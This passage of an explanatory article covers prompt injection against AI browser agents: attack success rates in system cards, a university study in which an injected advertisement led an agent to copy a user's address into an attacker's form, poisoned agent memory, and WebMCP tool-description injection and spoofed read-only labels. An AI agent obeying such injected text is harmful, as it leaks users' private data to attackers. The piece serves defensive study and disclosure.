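In the first test, an automated attacker tried and combined many techniques known to work. By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional security testers. It counts only attacks that the model came across, since an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the hostile page.

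The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with safeguards rose from 1.4% in the old test to 16.7% in the new one. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and the way it graded the results, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. But the probes from November 2025 did little against the new attacks, lowering their success rate by less than one percentage point. Liu found a similar weakness in other detectors when the text was unlike their training data.

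With updated probes and the check on actions, almost no attacks on the newer models succeeded. Anthropic reviewed the successful ones by hand and rated the harm of each as low. This is a big improvement, but it's hard to tell how well it carries over to new attacks, because Anthropic adds successful attacks to the library it uses to train its models and safeguards, and it doesn't say whether it kept the test's attacks out. It also gives no false alarm rate, so the safeguards could have reached 0% by blocking many harmless actions. The tests don't cover the newer model that Anthropic has since announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

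The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 tested attacks on a system that the model operated through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the latter rate fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have been enough to succeed 86% of the time, which is more often than 200 attempts actually did, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

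Other companies' numbers measure different things. BrowseSafe's 84% is the share of hostile pages that a detector caught, whether or not the agent would have obeyed them. OpenAI's 50% is the success rate of one office email. Google uses attack success rates to test changes to Chrome, but Parker gives no figures. Nobody can rank the products from these results. Ranking them would require a test with the same attacks, tasks and number of attempts for every browser, each with its normal safeguards on.

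### What can an injection reach if it works?

In a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner looked at whether a successful injection could get around the same-origin policy and carry data from one site to another. They tested the latest stable version of each browser on a Mac in late January and early February 2026.

Their test pages were about someone called Alice. The main page contained the sentence "I like cats", and a frame embedded in it from another domain contained "I like horses". They asked each agent which animals Alice liked, and if the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Similar pages tested whether the agents read other tabs, hidden text and passwords. They counted a behaviour if they saw it once, and repeated failed requests at least three times in new chats.

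They also asked the agents to do whatever a page instructed, and the page instructed them to type into its boxes. Getting an agent to comply this way is much easier than in a real attack, because the user has told it to obey the page.

| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Types when the user asks | Obeyed the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
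| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

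An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read one site's content and type into another's. Suppose a shop's order page shows the customer's address and also an advertisement that contains an injection. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the injection tells the agent to copy the summary, including the address, into a form in the advertisement, which automatically submits it to the attacker. The browser still stops the advertisement's own code from reading the address on the order page, but the agent has typed the address into the advertisement's form.

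Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft in Atlas's Agent Mode, using a simplified injection. It worked in both directions between an embedded frame and the page around it. Stealing from the surrounding page is the more realistic threat, because sites with secrets usually prevent other sites from embedding them while the user is logged in. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them and weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one.

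Chrome's result is consistent with Parker's account. The full design would hide irrelevant frames from Gemini, but the first version didn't have a separate list of readable origins.

The researchers also worried that Claude for Chrome could read passwords shown only as dots, as Atlas could in Agent Mode, and that it could run its own code in any page or frame. Claude could run code this widely because Anthropic had built it as an extension with access to every site. In one demonstration, an embedded frame contained instructions to change the page around it, and Claude made the change after the user confirmed.

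Edge and Firefox were safer mainly because their agents could do less. Neither could have put the rice cooker in the basket, for example. Edge's Copilot read every open tab but couldn't click or type on a page. Firefox gave the chatbot only the main page's text, in a message that the user could see.

#### False information in an agent's memory

One of the attacks in the study needs no injection. Comet, Atlas and Gemini could all use information from past chats in a different tab. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had collected from several pages. If the information on one of those pages had been false, Comet could have included it in the list.

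The researchers give the example of a phishing page with a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent may recognise the page as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may remember the number but not where it came from. A list of permitted sites can't prevent this unless the agent's memory also records the source of each fact.

#### How the companies responded

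The researchers reported their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete attack with a working injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developer hadn't replied when the paper went to press. An online FAQ from April 2026 lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied, and omits Perplexity, so one of the two Firefox entries is probably a mistake.

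The study doesn't measure how often Atlas leaks data, so OpenAI's objection is fair on that point. But OpenAI expects some injections to succeed, and the study shows what the attacker gets when one does. The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. In the FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Later in 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested such browsers with a purpose-built benchmark and also found that they violated the policy.

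### Tools that websites offer to agents

Chrome is also testing WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), which lets a website offer tools that an agent can use directly. A shop could provide a tool that searches its rice cookers, so the agent wouldn't have to find the search box and read the results off the page.

In June 2026, Google (2026) published security guidance for developers of agents that use these tools. It warns that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, and that an honest site's tool can return a customer comment containing an injection. Google recommends a mix of measures much like Chrome's own: limits on which origins the agent can use, user confirmation, a classifier for tool descriptions and results, and a critic that checks each planned tool call. It also suggests rejecting very long results, since more untrusted text gives an attacker more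 room.

Developers can also mark untrusted text for the model. The easy way is to put special tags around it, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the rest of their text appear to be outside the tags. Google's stronger option converts the text into Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so the attacker's tags no longer look like tags. This makes the text about a third longer, and the model still has to decode and read it.

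Google's guidance for site owners, updated in September (Google, 2026), introduces labels that could supply some of the provenance missing from ordinary web pages. An owner can label a tool as returning untrusted content (such as reviews), having serious consequences (such as a payment), or only reading information. The untrusted-content label is close to what Nikolić and colleagues wanted from site owners. Because it applies to a whole tool, a shop should offer its own prices and its customers' reviews through separate tools.

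The site supplies the labels, so they are only as reliable as the site. A dishonest shop can leave off the warning about untrusted content, so an agent shouldn't treat a missing warning as a sign that the content is safe. The read-only label is riskier. Google tells developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly indicates otherwise, so a hostile site could avoid a confirmation by calling its tool read-only.

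Even an honest owner may not control every tool on the site. Many sites run other companies' scripts, for example to show advertisements. Yu and Yeh (2026) describe an attack in which such a script adds a malicious tool while the agent is using the site. The script normally runs with the site's own origin, so a rule that trusts that origin would also let the agent use the malicious tool.
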